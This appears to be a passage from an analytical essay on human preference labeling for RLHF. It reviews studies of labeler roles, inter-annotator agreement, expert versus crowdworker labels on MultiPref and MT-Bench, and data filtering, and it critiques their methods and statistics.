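Much of their other advice resembles what OpenAI did in 2020, including practice items with feedback and a small, carefully chosen team. They also propose that labelers rate at least ten practice summaries within one point of the experts' ratings on a six-point scale. If the experts' ratings are evenly spread, somebody clicking at random would succeed on about 44% of summaries and reach ten successes after about 23 attempts, so the test needs a limit on attempts. The paper presents no experiment on whether its proposals improve labels.

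Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that the right way to check labelers' work depends on their role. They may be standing in for researchers who don't have time to judge everything, in which case disagreement with a researcher is an error. They may be supplying evidence about facts or public opinion. Or they may have authority of their own because they represent the people a system affects. Agreement with researchers is a sensible test of stand-ins but a bad test of a public sample, since removing people who disagree with the researchers removes the opinions the sample was meant to capture.

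Coyne puts OpenAI's summary projects and InstructGPT in the stand-in category, and Anthropic's assistant and DeepMind's Sparrow in the evidence category. The stand-in category fits the summary projects well, but InstructGPT less clearly. Coyne quotes InstructGPT's researchers as saying that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, but that is the second item on a list of four, after the labelers' preferences. Sparrow's labelers applied rules that DeepMind's researchers had written, which looks much like standing in for those researchers.

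Two of OpenAI's criteria for hiring InstructGPT labelers conflicted. The researchers asked candidates which cultural groups' sensitivities they understood, presumably because labelers might know things the researchers didn't. But they also scored candidates on how often their flags matched the researchers' own, so a candidate who correctly spotted an insult that every researcher had missed would have received a lower score.

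Coyne suggests that vague instructions may explain some of the low agreement in the field. Three careful labelers could disagree about whether an answer is "harmless" because one applies what they take to be company policy, another follows their own conscience, and a third goes by what most people would probably think.

A laboratory can often tell mistakes from differences in values by asking the labeler again. Someone who chose an answer with a wrong date will usually change their mind when shown the correct date, but a labeler who prefers a blunt answer about a medical worry will probably still prefer it a week later. Anthropic's 63% agreement rate must reflect both kinds of disagreement, because its labelers mistakenly rewarded dead links and also, as the researchers intended, applied their own ideas of harm.

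### Easy comparisons and hard ones

High agreement doesn't always produce the best reward model. In an experiment by Gooding and Mansoor, a mixture of high- and low-agreement pairs produced the most accurate one. They also tested what each model had learned by having the models score news summaries that experts had rated on four qualities, then measuring how closely the models' rankings matched the experts'. In the table, 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship.

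| Training pairs | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Mixture | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random sample | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

The model trained on the highest-agreement pairs was best at recognizing summaries that matched the facts in the article. The model trained on the mixture was best at judging coherence and the choice of important content, but much worse at judging factual accuracy. So a laboratory that keeps only the pairs its labelers agree on may get a reward model that is good at catching factual errors but less good at judging whether a summary covers the important content.

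Gooding and Mansoor also trained a small summarizing model with each reward model, and the mixture again did best. But they scored those summaries with ROUGE, a word-matching formula whose scores had matched the preferences of OpenAI's labelers only slightly more often than chance.

This experiment sorted comparisons by labeler agreement rather than sorting the labelers themselves, so it doesn't show that careless labelers are harmless. It does give a reason to include some difficult items, but the model trained on low-agreement pairs, where labelers came closest to splitting evenly, did worst on nearly every measure.

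### Experts and crowdworkers on the same items

If careful selection matters, screened experts should give noticeably different labels from ordinary crowdworkers. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) tested this on MultiPref, a public dataset of 10,461 comparisons between chatbot answers. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each comparison.

The two experts who judged an item gave different labels 50.1% of the time, counting ties as a separate answer. Jha therefore concentrated on the 2,885 items where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers agreed with each other. On these, the experts and crowdworkers gave different labels 23.6% of the time and picked opposite winners 9.2% of the time.

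Jha takes this as evidence that it matters whom a laboratory hires, but ordinary mistakes could produce a similar figure. If two pairs of people with the same standards each picked the better answer 82% of the time per person, with independent errors, the pairs would contradict each other on about 9% of the items where both were unanimous. To show that expertise made the difference, Jha would have needed to compare two separate pairs of crowdworkers in the same way.

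A smaller dataset, MT-Bench, allows a comparison closer to OpenAI's, because the researchers who built it judged some of the same items as experts they recruited. On 246 items where each group was unanimous, the two groups gave different labels 30.5% of the time and chose opposite winners 8.5% of the time. Even hired experts may therefore not always label items as a research team would.

Experts and crowdworkers ranked the six models in MultiPref in the same order because their differences on single items mostly canceled out. Jha warns that this was partly luck. He estimates that switching groups would change the order of at least two models 28% of the time with six models and 86% of the time with ten. Reward models may be more sensitive to the choice of labelers because they learn from individual comparisons, but Jha did not train any.

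*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that both the text and the labeler affect agreement. In the study, 165 crowdworkers in the United States annotated ten texts on which language models had agreed most and ten on which the models had agreed least. Two crowdworkers were 14 percentage points more likely to disagree on the second group, so some disagreement comes from the material. But the crowdworkers also agreed less with the study's human coders than language models did, on both easy and hard tasks, so better labelers would have helped.

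### Better filters and clearer instructions

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) compared two ways of cleaning MultiPref data. One relied on labelers' stated confidence. The other estimated each labeler's reliability and used that to find and remove inconsistent comparisons. Models trained on data cleaned the second way scored 40.7, 38.3 and 46.6 on three measures, against 38.7, 36.1 and 45.2 for the first.

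These gains of 1.4 to 2.2 points suggest that a labeler's record is a better guide than their confidence. They also fit OpenAI's experience in 2020, when removing low-confidence labels made the reward model worse. But MultiPref has four judgments of every item, which makes it possible to estimate reliability, while OpenAI usually had only one.

Clearer instructions may achieve more than filtering. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test for reward models that judge answers about images, used experts hired through Surge AI at $250 an hour. Three experts judged whether each answer was correct. All three agreed only 61% of the time at first, and 75% after the instructions were improved.

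Those rates look lower than OpenAI's because they count only the cases where all three people agreed. On a yes-or-no question, if three people aren't unanimous, exactly one of the three pairs still agrees. A unanimity rate of 61% therefore means that two people agreed 74% of the time on average, and a rate of 75% means they agreed 83% of the time. At the start, experts paid $250 an hour agreed about as often as OpenAI's labelers had on Reddit summaries, although they were answering a different kind of question. The team compared rates before and after the change, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

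Higher agreement doesn't guarantee a better model. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) says it is unclear how the quality of preference labels affects the performance of the resulting model. *Skywork-Reward-V2* offers some evidence of a link. Its reward models tended to learn superficial patterns such as formatting when trained on a mix of comparisons that reflected opposite preferences. Models trained on verified comparisons, made under a clear written protocol, did substantially better on every benchmark. Because verification and the protocol were used together, this result doesn't separate the effect of checking labels from that of telling people what to look for.
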